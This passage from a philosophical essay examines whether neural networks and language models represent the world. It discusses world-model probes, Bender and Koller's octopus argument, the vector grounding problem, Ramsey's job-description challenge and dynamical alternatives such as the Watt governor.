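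The championship network's poor score may partly reflect its task, which was to predict experts' moves rather than all legal moves. Experts don't make every legal move, so a network that predicts their moves well should give many legal moves a very low probability, and it will make errors on a test that requires it to allow them all. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this network's predictions depend on more than legality. When they measured how much editing each square changed the top prediction, the random-game network's prediction depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network's also depended on many others. The difference in task can't explain why the championship network responded differently to the same board after different openings, unless the order of moves reveals something about the players.

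Language models showed a similar gap on small logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues gave them statements about where three people were sitting, such as "Person A is in seat 1". GPT-4 always answered correctly when the statements settled the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which checks whether a model accepts the same further statements after two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements open.

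Yildirim and Paul give a less formal example from 2023. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, it answered correctly all ten times. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Both questions describe the same situation, so a model that worked out how the objects would behave should give the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were. These models are old now, and their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the same tests can be used on any model.

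### How much of a patchwork a model can be

Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLMs*, concludes that there is some evidence of world models in transformers trained on narrow domains, such as board games and mazes, but not yet strong evidence of abstract ones in large language models. She also cites evidence that the abilities of large language models come from large "bags of heuristics". She recommends asking what questions a given world model should enable a system to answer, and how easily.

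That recommendation helps because both halves of Yildirim and Paul's definition come in degrees. A structure can match only part of a domain, and a network can rely on it for only some tasks. Yildirim and Paul think a coarse model is enough for most purposes, since a detailed simulation of physical objects is demanding and people rarely need one. A driver who knows only the main roads of Toronto still has a partial map of the city.

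A partial map and a patchwork of rules differ in how their errors are organised. A driver with a partial map has the same gaps whichever way they arrive at a junction, and correcting one road in the map would improve every route that uses it. If a network instead has a separate rule for each common approach to an intersection, changing one rule leaves the others as they were.

An experimenter could test for this difference in the Manhattan networks with the method Li and colleagues used on Othello. The experimenter would edit the activation until the probe's output was a different intersection, then check whether the network gave directions that were legal from there. If it did, regardless of the route to the original intersection, the network would be using its location to choose directions. If it continued as though it were still on the old route, the probe would have found a location that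 the network tracks but doesn't use to choose directions.

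## Whether text-trained models can represent the world

If such an edit worked on one of the Manhattan networks, it would show that the network uses the edited state. But the network has only received written routes, so the state might be about a street corner in New York, or only about a position in text. The same question applies to language models on a larger scale, because they learn about cities, colours and dates from what people write about them.

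### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

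The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A talked about similar things. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms, such as marks on a page, and what people intend to communicate with them. A language model's training data contain only the forms, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation. Their conclusion concerns understanding a language, but Williams notes that the story raises a similar challenge for internal representations. In his view it is most forceful if we assume that causal or informational relations are the only source of content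 about the world. The argument is then:

- A state can be about a thing in the world only if a causal or informational relation connects it to that thing.
- A model trained only on text has no such relation to anything except text.
- Therefore, its states are about text at most.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction is now much less convincing, since Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests. But good replies don't refute the argument about content, because a model might produce them by following patterns in text.

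### Contact through other people's words

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a text-only model is causally connected to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. They add that a state can represent something that neither causes it nor results from it. For example, falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, and the reading represents the storm.

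People also depend on long causal chains. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a post on the Brains Blog that most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only from books, diagrams and other people. They concede that a text-only model differs substantially from biological systems because it depends on such chains completely.

Williams sees a significant obstacle to relying on these chains. People often write about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so a word is a poor guide to whether the thing it refers to is present. Suppose there is a coconut within reach in 5% of the cases in which someone writes "coconut", and in 0.1% of other cases. A coconut is then 50 times as likely to be there when someone writes the word, so the word carries information about coconuts. But a state that tracked the word perfectly and meant "there is a coconut here" would be wrong 19 times out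 of 20. A beaver's tail slap can mean danger despite that many false alarms, because diving helps only when there is danger. By contrast, predicting the next word of a message about coconuts works just as well when there isn't one nearby.

The causal connection to the world is stronger for general facts. If Paris were not the capital of France, people would write different things about it, so a model's weights can carry a lot of information about capitals. But they carry at least as much information about what people write, and text about Sherlock Holmes's address is as consistent as text about real addresses. The causal connection makes it possible for the model to represent the world, but correlation alone gives no more reason to think that it represents the world than that it represents text.

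Some philosophers argue that a model's words have meaning but make no claim about its internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which Millière and Buckner discuss, draws on Saul Kripke's view that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to its introduction. Someone can refer to a historical figure while knowing almost nothing about them, so a model's words might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. "Paris" in a chatbot's reply might then refer to the city. That wouldn't show that any activation is about the city, just as a person who reads French aloud phonetically may utter a true sentence without having the thought it expresses.

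### Content without contact

The claim that content requires causal contact also faces objections. People can think about the number seven, but nobody has causal contact with it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums, but later it learned to map numbers onto a circle and add them there. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as evidence against the view that language models merely memorise. If the circle represents numbers, the case is also evidence against requiring causal contact, since the network has no more contact with numbers than mathematicians do.

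For ordinary things, knowing how they relate to one another might partly substitute for contact with them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Patel and Pavlick's 2022 experiments with GPT-3, a text-only model. The prompts contained grids of 0s with a single 1, along with the direction in which the 1 lay. After examples covering only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer for south and west, even on rotated grids, where it had to infer the directions from the examples. GPT-3 had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect all of them to the grid. But the grids were themselves text, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine content.

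They also suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this. They have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they think it carries information about the catapult, because the octopus can predict what people will say about it. This fits poorly with Bender and Koller's story, in which the octopus has to give a stock reply.

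### Matching the world by matching text

Williams thinks that structure could give a text-only model content about the world, but that a version of the octopus argument applies here. A structural correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, and the model may be exploiting a correspondence with text rather than with the world.

Colours show the difficulty. People use "navy" and "blue" in similar contexts, and "navy" and "orange" in less similar ones, so the use of colour words mirrors the similarities between colours. Let N be a relation among a model's activations, T a relation among the uses of words, and C a relation among colours. Suppose f maps activations to words and g maps words to colours, with

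N(x, y) if and only if T(f(x), f(y)), and

T(a, b) if and only if C(g(a), g(b)).

Activations that mirror the use of colour words also mirror colours, at least to the extent that the use of those words does. We would therefore expect the match that Abdou and colleagues found between activations and colours even if the model represented only words. The same could be true of Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, if texts mention nearby towns in similar contexts.

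To choose between the two correspondences, Williams asks which one explains the model's success. This test seems to favour the correspondence with text, because a model that takes in and produces only text appears to have no task that concerns colours or cities.

He replies that a text output can also be a true or false answer to a question. On his view, training determines whether giving true answers is the model's task, so a model trained with feedback from human reviewers can have tasks that concern the world.

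Even a model with only pre-training might represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a country's real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. But it might instead use only associations between the names of countries and cities, so knowing its task isn't enough to determine what its states are about.

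Williams proposes to settle whether a text-trained model represents the world or the text by intervening on its activations. The experiment needs cases in which the two differ. He suggests that "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with Abuja. Experimenters could change the activations at some layer to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the common pairs of words more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means giving higher probabilities to the words that people actually write. For a model with feedback training, it means giving more accurate answers.

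Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023 with the pre-trained models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed the activations closer to the true coordinates or further away. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by their truth, which is the wrong standard for models trained only to predict text, and that they didn't test a rival structure based on how often words occur together.

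The result of the full experiment would depend on the choice of rival. Counts of how often "Australia" occurs near "Sydney" are a crude summary of text, and a model that relied only on them would complete "The capital of Australia is" badly. A rival that included everything people write after that phrase would predict the text perfectly, so no correspondence with the world could do better for a purely pre-trained model. Williams limits the rival to statistical relations among some important groups of words, which avoids this result but leaves open which relations to include.

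### The vector grounding problem

The octopus argument descends from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for AI programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) extends the problem to language models, which compute with vectors. A word's vector isn't arbitrary, since training moves it close to the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts. But its position relative to other vectors doesn't connect it to anything outside language.

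"Grounding" can refer to a representation's links to the senses, other words, a shared conversation or a store of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the vector grounding problem concerns only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires that the internal states stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

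They hold that language models can meet both conditions. The people who wrote the training text link the model causally to the world. Further training for factual accuracy supplies the selection, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world. Neither condition requires a model to see or move.

The two conditions together are more demanding than correlation, but feedback doesn't always favour true answers. If reviewers all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour the states that led to "Sydney". The case that a model's states represent the world is therefore strongest where reviewers know the facts or check them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the problem but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

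Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, without feedback, to give a model's states functions that concern the world, especially in formal domains. Their example is a network like Othello-GPT, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move. Millière and Buckner doubt that next-token prediction in general can do this. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic, arguing that predicting the words of a physics textbook would be easier for a model with some grasp of physics. They use this point against the "stochastic parrots" view, on which language models only reproduce statistical patterns in their training text. They also object that the view might rule out human understanding, since people learn from statistical patterns too.

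If language models have contents of their own, those contents may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training may lead a model to track features of the world that help with prediction or reward but that people have no word for. A probe for "city" or "true" would then only approximate what the model represents.

### Content without correction

A model can have states that are about Poland even if its information about Poland is out of date. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on whether models have content and neglected whether anything lets models find and correct new mistakes. That depends on what he calls the arrangement, which is the model together with any records, tools, sensors or reviewers available for a task.

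Reynolds distinguishes two ways in which facts can constrain an output. Derivative answerability comes from writers checking and correcting what they write, since some effects of this may survive in a model trained on their text. Live answerability requires some way for a new discrepancy with the facts to affect the model's current output. If Poland moved its capital tomorrow, the change could not affect the output of a text-only model with fixed weights, however accurate its training text had been.

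His main example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it with a calibrated instrument, and an error would show up in the instrument's logs and standards. A text-only model can produce the same sentence because numbers like this are common in laboratory reports. The two sentences have the same truth conditions, and the model's may be true, but nothing connects it to the sample.

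Reynolds describes an arrangement by its profile, a record of the routes that constrain it and which of them can check which others. He uses profiles to predict where an addition should help. Access to records should help most with tasks that lack records, and checking a model's answers against each other should help most with inconsistency. Feedback on human preferences should improve conversation before it improves answerability to the facts. Equal gains on every task would count against the account. Each addition might instead help simply by supplying more relevant information, so Reynolds requires his profiles to predict new combinations of routes and tasks better than a model based on information alone.

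These predictions are only about reliability, so someone could accept all of them and still agree with Bender and Koller about what the model's states represent.

### Images, bodies and tools

Many current systems aren't limited to text, which is why Goldstein and Levinstein call the octopus argument fragile. Vision-language models process images and text together and can place a picture of a cat near the word "cat" in a shared activation space. Images also weaken the objection from absent things, because an ordinary photograph of a coconut requires one in front of the camera, whereas people can write about a coconut when none is present.

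Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, though, that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for content about the world. A model trained on images might learn only patterns of pixels, just as a text-only model might learn only patterns of words. A body isn't sufficient either. If developers connect a trained language model to a robot, and another program turns the model's instructions into movements, the model's states don't acquire new functions just because the robot moves.

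Training that connects perception with action makes a bigger difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's movements and records of its bodily states. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that change the world in a certain way. If training selected a state that tracks a cup's position because it led the gripper to the cup, the state's success depended on the cup itself, and a description of the cup wouldn't have been enough.

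In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without any examples of what the programs do when they run. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so this training data would contain programs but not their meanings. A model that can use tools to run its code and read the output gets the missing examples of that function.

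A tool that developers add after training gives the model new information and, in Reynolds's terms, a live route for correction. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, adding the tool doesn't by itself give the model's states new functions, but training the model with it can, if the rewards depend on what the program actually did.

Tools also make it harder to say what has the content. An agent may combine several language models with a search engine, a store of notes and a program that runs code. If Poland moved its capital and the agent looked up the new one and wrote it in its notes, the notes would be correct while the model's weights would still make Warsaw the more likely answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, to the planning module or to the whole system over time, and suggest that different components may get their contents in different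 ways.

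## The job-description challenge

People who disagree about whether a language model's states are about the world or about text usually agree that the states function as representations of something. William Ramsey thinks this claim needs its own argument. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he traces his doubts to his time as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, when researchers there were building connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. He kept asking how the units in these models served as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

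*Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of Ramsey's book, argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to describe, in physical or computational terms, something the state does that we can recognise as representing. Ramsey calls this the job-description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that some organ contains a pump but, when asked how the structure works as a pump, can say only that it absorbs a certain chemical. That answer describes a sponge, because a pump has to move material from one place to another.

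The challenge is hard because the representations we know best all have users with minds. A hiker who reads a compass needle knows what north is and wants to get home. A brain or a network contains no such user, and supposing that it did would only raise the question of how that user's own representations work. But a description that leaves out the user can easily end up describing something other than a representation, such as a link in a causal chain. Ramsey thinks that Millikan's theory leaves the user unexplained, because it doesn't explain what it is for a part of the brain to consume a representation. He thinks that Dretske's theory describes a mechanism clearly enough, but that the mechanism doesn't represent anything.

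The compass also shows why a theory of content doesn't answer the challenge. Someone could know that the needle is about north because its position depends on magnetic north, without knowing that people steer by it.

Ramsey asks whether calling a state a representation helps to explain what the system does, and he admits that the answer takes some judgement. He isn't asking whether we could describe the system in terms of representations, because we can describe anything that way. For example, we could say that a rock behaves as if it believed that it should sit still. He also isn't asking whether we have to use such a description, because physics could in principle describe any system without mentioning representations.

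### Two notions that pass

Ramsey finds four notions of representation in theories of the mind. Two belong mainly to classical computational theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in a conventional computer program.

The input-output notion comes from explaining a complicated ability by breaking it into simpler ones. Suppose a program works out a restaurant bill with a 15% tip. One component adds up the prices and passes on 40, and another turns the 40 into 6. The second component computes a tip only if the 40 and the 6 stand for amounts of money. Otherwise, the explanation of how the program gets the bill right fails. Ramsey concludes that the components' inputs and outputs have to be representations.

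The structural notion covers the internal models and maps discussed earlier. Ramsey's simplest example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. The groove guides the car because its shape matches the road's, and nobody has to interpret it. According to a review of *Representation Reconsidered* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the core idea is that treating such states as representations explains how the system solves its problem.

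### Two notions that fail

Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents an edge or a face because it responds reliably to edges or faces. In the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey calls such states receptors and argues that viewing them as representations explains nothing. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) reports that his main comparison is with a gun's firing pin. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, so if reliable response were enough, the pin would represent the trigger's position. By the same reasoning, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. The pin is in fact a relay, meaning that one event moves it and its movement then causes another event.

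Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with a tap that turns on when its infrared sensor detects a hand. Although we could say that the tap recognises hands, its sensor does the same job as the handle of an ordinary tap, which is to turn the water on, and nobody thinks a handle represents anything.

The last notion is tacit representation. In a connectionist network, no single weight corresponds to a single fact, so researchers say that the weights together hold the network's knowledge. In the chapter *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey argues that this view ties what a system represents to its dispositions and so confuses the two. A rubber ball is disposed to bounce, and its molecular structure explains why, but nothing in the ball represents bouncing.

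Ramsey thinks that many connectionist theories could turn out to be right once connectionists stop calling relays representations. He compares representations in these theories to the solid spheres that carried the stars around the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy. Copernicus had the earth turn, so the stars could stay still and needed nothing to hold them in place, yet he and others kept the spheres.

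### Hidden units as firing pins

The number unit fits Ramsey's description of a receptor. A plural subject usually makes its value high, and a high value makes "are" more likely. The usual evidence that a unit like this represents something is also available for a firing pin:

| Test | Number unit | Firing pin |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe predicts the subject's number from the unit's value | A probe predicts whether someone pulled the trigger from the pin's position |
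| Removal | Setting the unit to 0 makes the network choose more wrong verbs | Taking the pin out stops the gun firing |
| Steering | Setting the unit to +1 makes the network prefer "are" | Striking the pin fires the gun with the trigger untouched |
| Correction | Raising the unit after "The children" fixes the verb | Holding the pin back when someone drops the gun prevents an accidental shot |

If the gun's task is to fire exactly when someone pulls the trigger, the firing pin meets Harding's three criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. It arguably meets Yetman's four conditions too. He counts any organised physical entity as a system and allows any feature to be represented, and a gun responds robustly to its trigger. Since he claims his conditions are sufficient, he would have to accept that the pin represents the trigger or explain which condition it fails. Harding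 offers only building blocks for a theory, so she could say that another building block is needed to exclude the pin.

Akagi agrees with Ramsey that it is absurd to say firing pins represent anything, but he rejects another premise of the argument. He defends a version of the receptor notion that keeps some of Dretske's appeal to function.

The verdict on weights is easier to assess with a single weight. Training set the weight from the number unit to the verb at about 2.2. If the unit had matched the right verb in 80% of sentences instead of 90%, the weight would have settled at ln 4 ≈ 1.4. The weight therefore carries information about the unit's reliability, and it has its value because of that reliability. But no part of the network uses the weight as information about reliability. The network just multiplies the unit's activation by the weight, which produces a suitably strong preference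 for one verb.

Morgan objects that Ramsey's argument about tacit representation would also exclude the symbols in an ordinary computer. A computer may scatter a paragraph across its memory, and the pieces make up that paragraph only because the processor is disposed to read them in a certain way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a representation has to be a separate object, like a word on a page. But it doesn't show that the weight on the number unit is a representation, because nothing there corresponds to the processor's reading. There would be more reason to say that a network's weights represent a fact, such as what the capital of France is, if one change to them altered the model's answers wherever that fact mattered and left its other answers unchanged.

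### Whether a learned function is enough

Dretske's theory seems to answer the firing-pin comparison, since it also requires that the system recruited the state because of what it responds to, as training recruited the number unit.

Morgan reports that Ramsey replies with the example of a tree planted where its shadow will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter exploits the shadow's dependence on the sun's position, but only to keep someone cool. If the planter used the shadow to tell the time, it would represent the sun's position, as a sundial's shadow does. The firing pin raises the same problem, since gunmakers chose it because it moves when someone pulls the trigger. A state can therefore have its place in a system because of what it responds to and still not be a representation.

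Morgan answers that the tree shows only that Dretske's conditions aren't sufficient. States that meet them could still be representations because of something else they do. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help the fly avoid extreme heat. Like the shade, these neurons keep something cool, but they may also inform the fly about where the heat is. Sprevak, whom Morgan quotes, makes the same point. Sprevak summarises Ramsey's view as the claim that mental representations are "wheels that do not turn anything" in psychological explanations. If Morgan is right, Ramsey has established this only for explanations that mention only a state's reliable response and its recruitment.

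The number unit also differs from the tree in a way that might matter. Shade cools people by itself, and a patch of sunlight couldn't replace it. A high value in the number unit has no such effect by itself. If we reversed the unit, so that it was −1 for plural subjects and +1 for singular ones, and changed its weight from 2.2 to −2.2, the network would behave exactly as before, because (−2.2) × (−1) = 2.2 × 1. The value is useful only because of what it correlates with, so it seems more like a symbol than like shade.

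But the tap's infrared sensor also passes this test, because an engineer could rewire the tap so that a low voltage turned on the water instead of a high one. Having an arbitrary code therefore distinguishes the number unit from firing pins and trees, but not from every device Ramsey would call a receptor.

### Whether structural models do anything more

Ramsey's argument also needs a difference between receptors and structural models, since he holds that only structural models meet the challenge. Morgan argues that no such difference exists. Many receptors are graded. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, bends further as the room warms, so the order of its positions matches the order of temperatures, which is a structural correspondence. Even cells that look like simple detectors may be graded. In 1988, Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out an object's shape from its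 shading. Some of its units came to respond like the edge detectors in the visual cortex, but their role was to extract information about curvature. Morgan argues that even a detector with only two states has a minimal structure of this kind.

Morgan also argues in the other direction, that structural models are receptors. Because almost any structure matches almost any other, a theory needs a way to pick out the match that counts. Ramsey thinks this depends on the ability we want to explain, so a map in a rat's brain is of the rat's surroundings because we want to know how it finds its way home. Morgan points out that the map would then have had no definite content until people studied rats. (Similarly, the content of a language model's state would depend on what a researcher wanted to explain.) He prefers Gallistel's account, in which the internal structure mirrors the outside one, causal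 influence from the outside structure sustains the match, and the internal structure guides behaviour. On that account, a structural model responds to what it represents, as a receptor does.

Ramsey's toy car is a problem for this half of the argument. Nothing in the car responds to the road, so if someone straightened the road, the car would still steer in an S and drive off it. The groove therefore fails Gallistel's second condition, unless the builder who copied the road into the groove counts as the causal influence it requires. Ramsey contrasts this car with one that steers by rods. When something pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns the opposite way. Unlike the car with the groove, this one needs a push for every turn.

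This difference may have more to do with working in the absence of the thing represented than with structure, as Morgan suspects. He thinks structural models seem special because philosophers confuse them with the mental models people use offline, for example when they remember or imagine something. He adds that structural representations also occur in plants, so a theory of the mind needs a richer notion of representation. This last point matters less for networks, because a state can represent something even if the system has no mind.

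Morgan's comparison can also count against structural models, because if they do nothing that receptors don't do, and receptors fail the challenge, then structural models fail too. The comparison alone doesn't settle whether both pass or both fail. If both pass, thermostats represent temperature, and perhaps firing pins represent triggers. If both fail, a rat's place cells represent nothing, even when the rat uses them to plan a route before moving. I find neither result attractive, which is a reason to look at what a system can do with a state instead of how the state came to match something in the world.

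### Poldrack's case for learned states

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that learned states in both brains and artificial networks meet the challenge. His main argument starts with a 1434 × 1076-pixel photograph of his cat, in which each pixel has one of 256 possible shades of grey. There are 256^1,542,984 possible pictures of that size, so no system could store the right label for each one. Yet image classifiers with tens of millions of adjustable numbers can label pictures they have never seen. Poldrack concludes that they must contain states whose structure matches that of the visible world, and that any system that behaves intelligently needs such states.

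The argument is convincing about lookup tables, but it doesn't show that the states do a representational job. A coin-sorting machine can sort an unlimited number of new coins using a few holes of different sizes. It generalises because the holes match the sizes of real coins, yet they just let some coins through and stop others, as a sieve does.

Poldrack accepts that responding reliably to something isn't enough to represent it. Cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, and he agrees that they are only receptors. He therefore adds that a representation can do its job when the thing it represents is absent. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that wasn't there. Electrical stimulation of face-sensitive brain areas has made people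 see illusory faces.

These experiments resemble steering a network, and the table shows that a firing pin can be steered too. Poldrack anticipates the objection that a state activated from outside isn't really independent of the stimulus. He replies with the philosopher Anthony Chemero's definition, which requires only that a state can sometimes perform its function without causal contact with its target. The pin meets that definition when someone strikes it without touching the trigger. If the mouse's neurons represent something and the pin doesn't, the reason must be what else the mouse can do with the neurons' activity.

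### A test that a firing pin would fail

Ward (2026) answers Ramsey's challenge for directive states, whose content is an outcome to bring about, by requiring that such a state can contribute to the outcome through different sorts of behaviour. By contrast, a firing pin that moves forward strikes the cartridge whatever else is happening. A similar requirement could apply to a state that describes something, like the number unit. Other parts of the network should be able to combine it with further information and get results that are right given what the state is about.

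Suppose a language model prefers to continue "The key" with "is" and "The key and the lock" with "are both". An experimenter changes the state at "key" from singular to plural. In the first sentence, "is" should change to "are". In the second, "are" should stay, because two things joined by "and" take a plural verb anyway, but "both" should lose probability to "all". The same edit would have different effects in the two sentences, and each effect would fit "keys". A unit with a single link to the verb would instead make "are" more likely in each sentence and have no effect on the word "both".

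Ramsey accepts that any system, including the classical programs that pass his challenge, can be described as parts affecting one another, so a sceptic can't dismiss a successful result just by describing the network that way. The result would also fit Ramsey's input-output notion if part of the network works out the number of the joined subject from the numbers of its parts. That part of the network can only be doing so if its inputs stand for those numbers, just as the program's second component computes a tip only if the 40 stands for money. It doesn't matter that training produced the procedure instead of a programmer. Morgan doubts the input-output notion because he thinks the point of breaking an ability into simpler ones is to reach parts that no longer deal with the original subject matter. The last stage does consist of such parts, because a computer only switches voltages there,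 but the tip still comes from an earlier stage that deals with money.

Some trained networks already come close to meeting the challenge. In the network that learned modular addition, the adding step needs inputs that stand for numbers. Othello-GPT is a better example, because the effect of editing one square of its internal board depended on the discs elsewhere, as the rules of the game require. Ramsey claimed in 2007 that connectionist theories rarely appeal to structural models. Whether or not that was true then, these networks contain states that play the kind of role he asked for.

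The number unit, with its single link to the verb, doesn't meet the job-description challenge. The directions that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT might meet it, since the network had to move information about the subject to another position before using it. But they measured only BERT's choice of verb, and a relay that switched verb forms would have given the same result.

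## Explaining networks without representations

Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that most so-called representations don't represent anything still has to explain how a network chooses the right verb. Some philosophers think we can explain this, along with much of what minds do, without mentioning representations. Others keep the word "representation" but deny that it names a special property that some internal states have and others lack.

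### The Watt governor

Early steam engines drove machinery that had to run at a steady speed, although the load and the steam pressure kept changing. James Watt's centrifugal governor kept the speed steady using a spindle that the engine turned, with two hinged arms that each carried a metal ball. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed down, the balls dropped and the valve opened.

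In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary governor that computes. The imaginary one would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again, using symbols for the quantities at each step. The real governor has no such steps or symbols. Van Gelder described its arms with a single equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

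Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The angle sets the valve and the valve affects the speed, so θ and ω continuously influence each other.

Van Gelder argued against saying that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle rises with the speed, but he argued that the two match only when the engine runs steadily. The arms then hold a constant angle, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). With half-metre arms and n = 1, the angle is 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. If the engine suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6, the angle is still 38° at that moment. Van Gelder also thought that "represents" was too simple a word for two quantities that constantly affect each other. Van Gelder (1998),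 in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, extended the idea to minds with the slogan that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

The lag is a weak reason to deny that the angle represents the speed, since thermometers lag too. William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the angle represents the speed because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had long endorsed van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel may be partly right. But a firing pin meets the same conditions, so Bechtel's argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Ramsey.

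We lose little by dropping the word "representation" here, because the equation already predicts how the governor's arms will move. Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, observes that we can think of the governor's parts as representations, but that we usually understand how it works without doing so. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that critics of representation rely too much on intuitions about such simple devices, and suggests comparing minds with analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which models a national economy with flowing water. Equations for the flow would describe the machine completely, but an economist couldn't use it without knowing which flow stands for savings.

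Equations also describe a neural network completely, so anyone with BERT's weights can calculate its output for any sentence, but only by doing all the arithmetic for that sentence. The claim that a direction represents grammatical number lets us predict that reversing the direction will turn "are" into "is" in sentences nobody has tried. Without such claims, we could predict the output for single sentences exactly but could make hardly any general predictions.

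Whether a dynamical description is better can also be an empirical question. Richmond describes a debate about the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement. Some neuroscientists model its cells as tuned to features of the body and its surroundings. Others model the whole region as a system whose state evolves by itself, producing commands as it evolves. The two groups argue about which model is more accurate and predicts more, and rarely about how to define representation.

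### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, such as those of simple animals, have no content, and that content arises only with shared practices such as language. They start from the kind of information that smoke carries about fire, which consists in the two varying together. Such a correlation can't be true or false, but Hutto and Myin think that content requires conditions of truth or accuracy. They call the task of explaining how covariation could give rise to these conditions the hard problem of content.

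Teleosemantics is the obvious reply, since a function sets a standard that a state can fail to meet. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection can direct a frog's response at flies, but deny that this gives the frog's state a truth condition. Selection favoured the response because it fed frogs, and this explanation holds whether we describe the target as a fly, as food or as a small dark thing. Something can also fail to perform its function without being false, as a heart does when it stops beating.

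This is a good argument about hearts, and perhaps about the number unit. It is less convincing about Othello-GPT, whose later layers choose moves that are legal on the board its activations encode. We can compare that board with the real one and find that some squares are right and others wrong, but we can't make such a comparison with a heart. Without referring to content, we could still say that editing the activations makes the network choose an illegal move. But we couldn't say that it chooses that particular move because the move would be legal if the encoded board were the real one.

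The hard problem also applies to Hutto and Myin's own view. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) reports that they acknowledge their framework doesn't explain the transition from minds without content to minds with it. Their view also doesn't settle whether the internal states of language models have content, as these models learn from the products of the practices that Hutto and Myin regard as the source of content.

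### Language models as look-up tables

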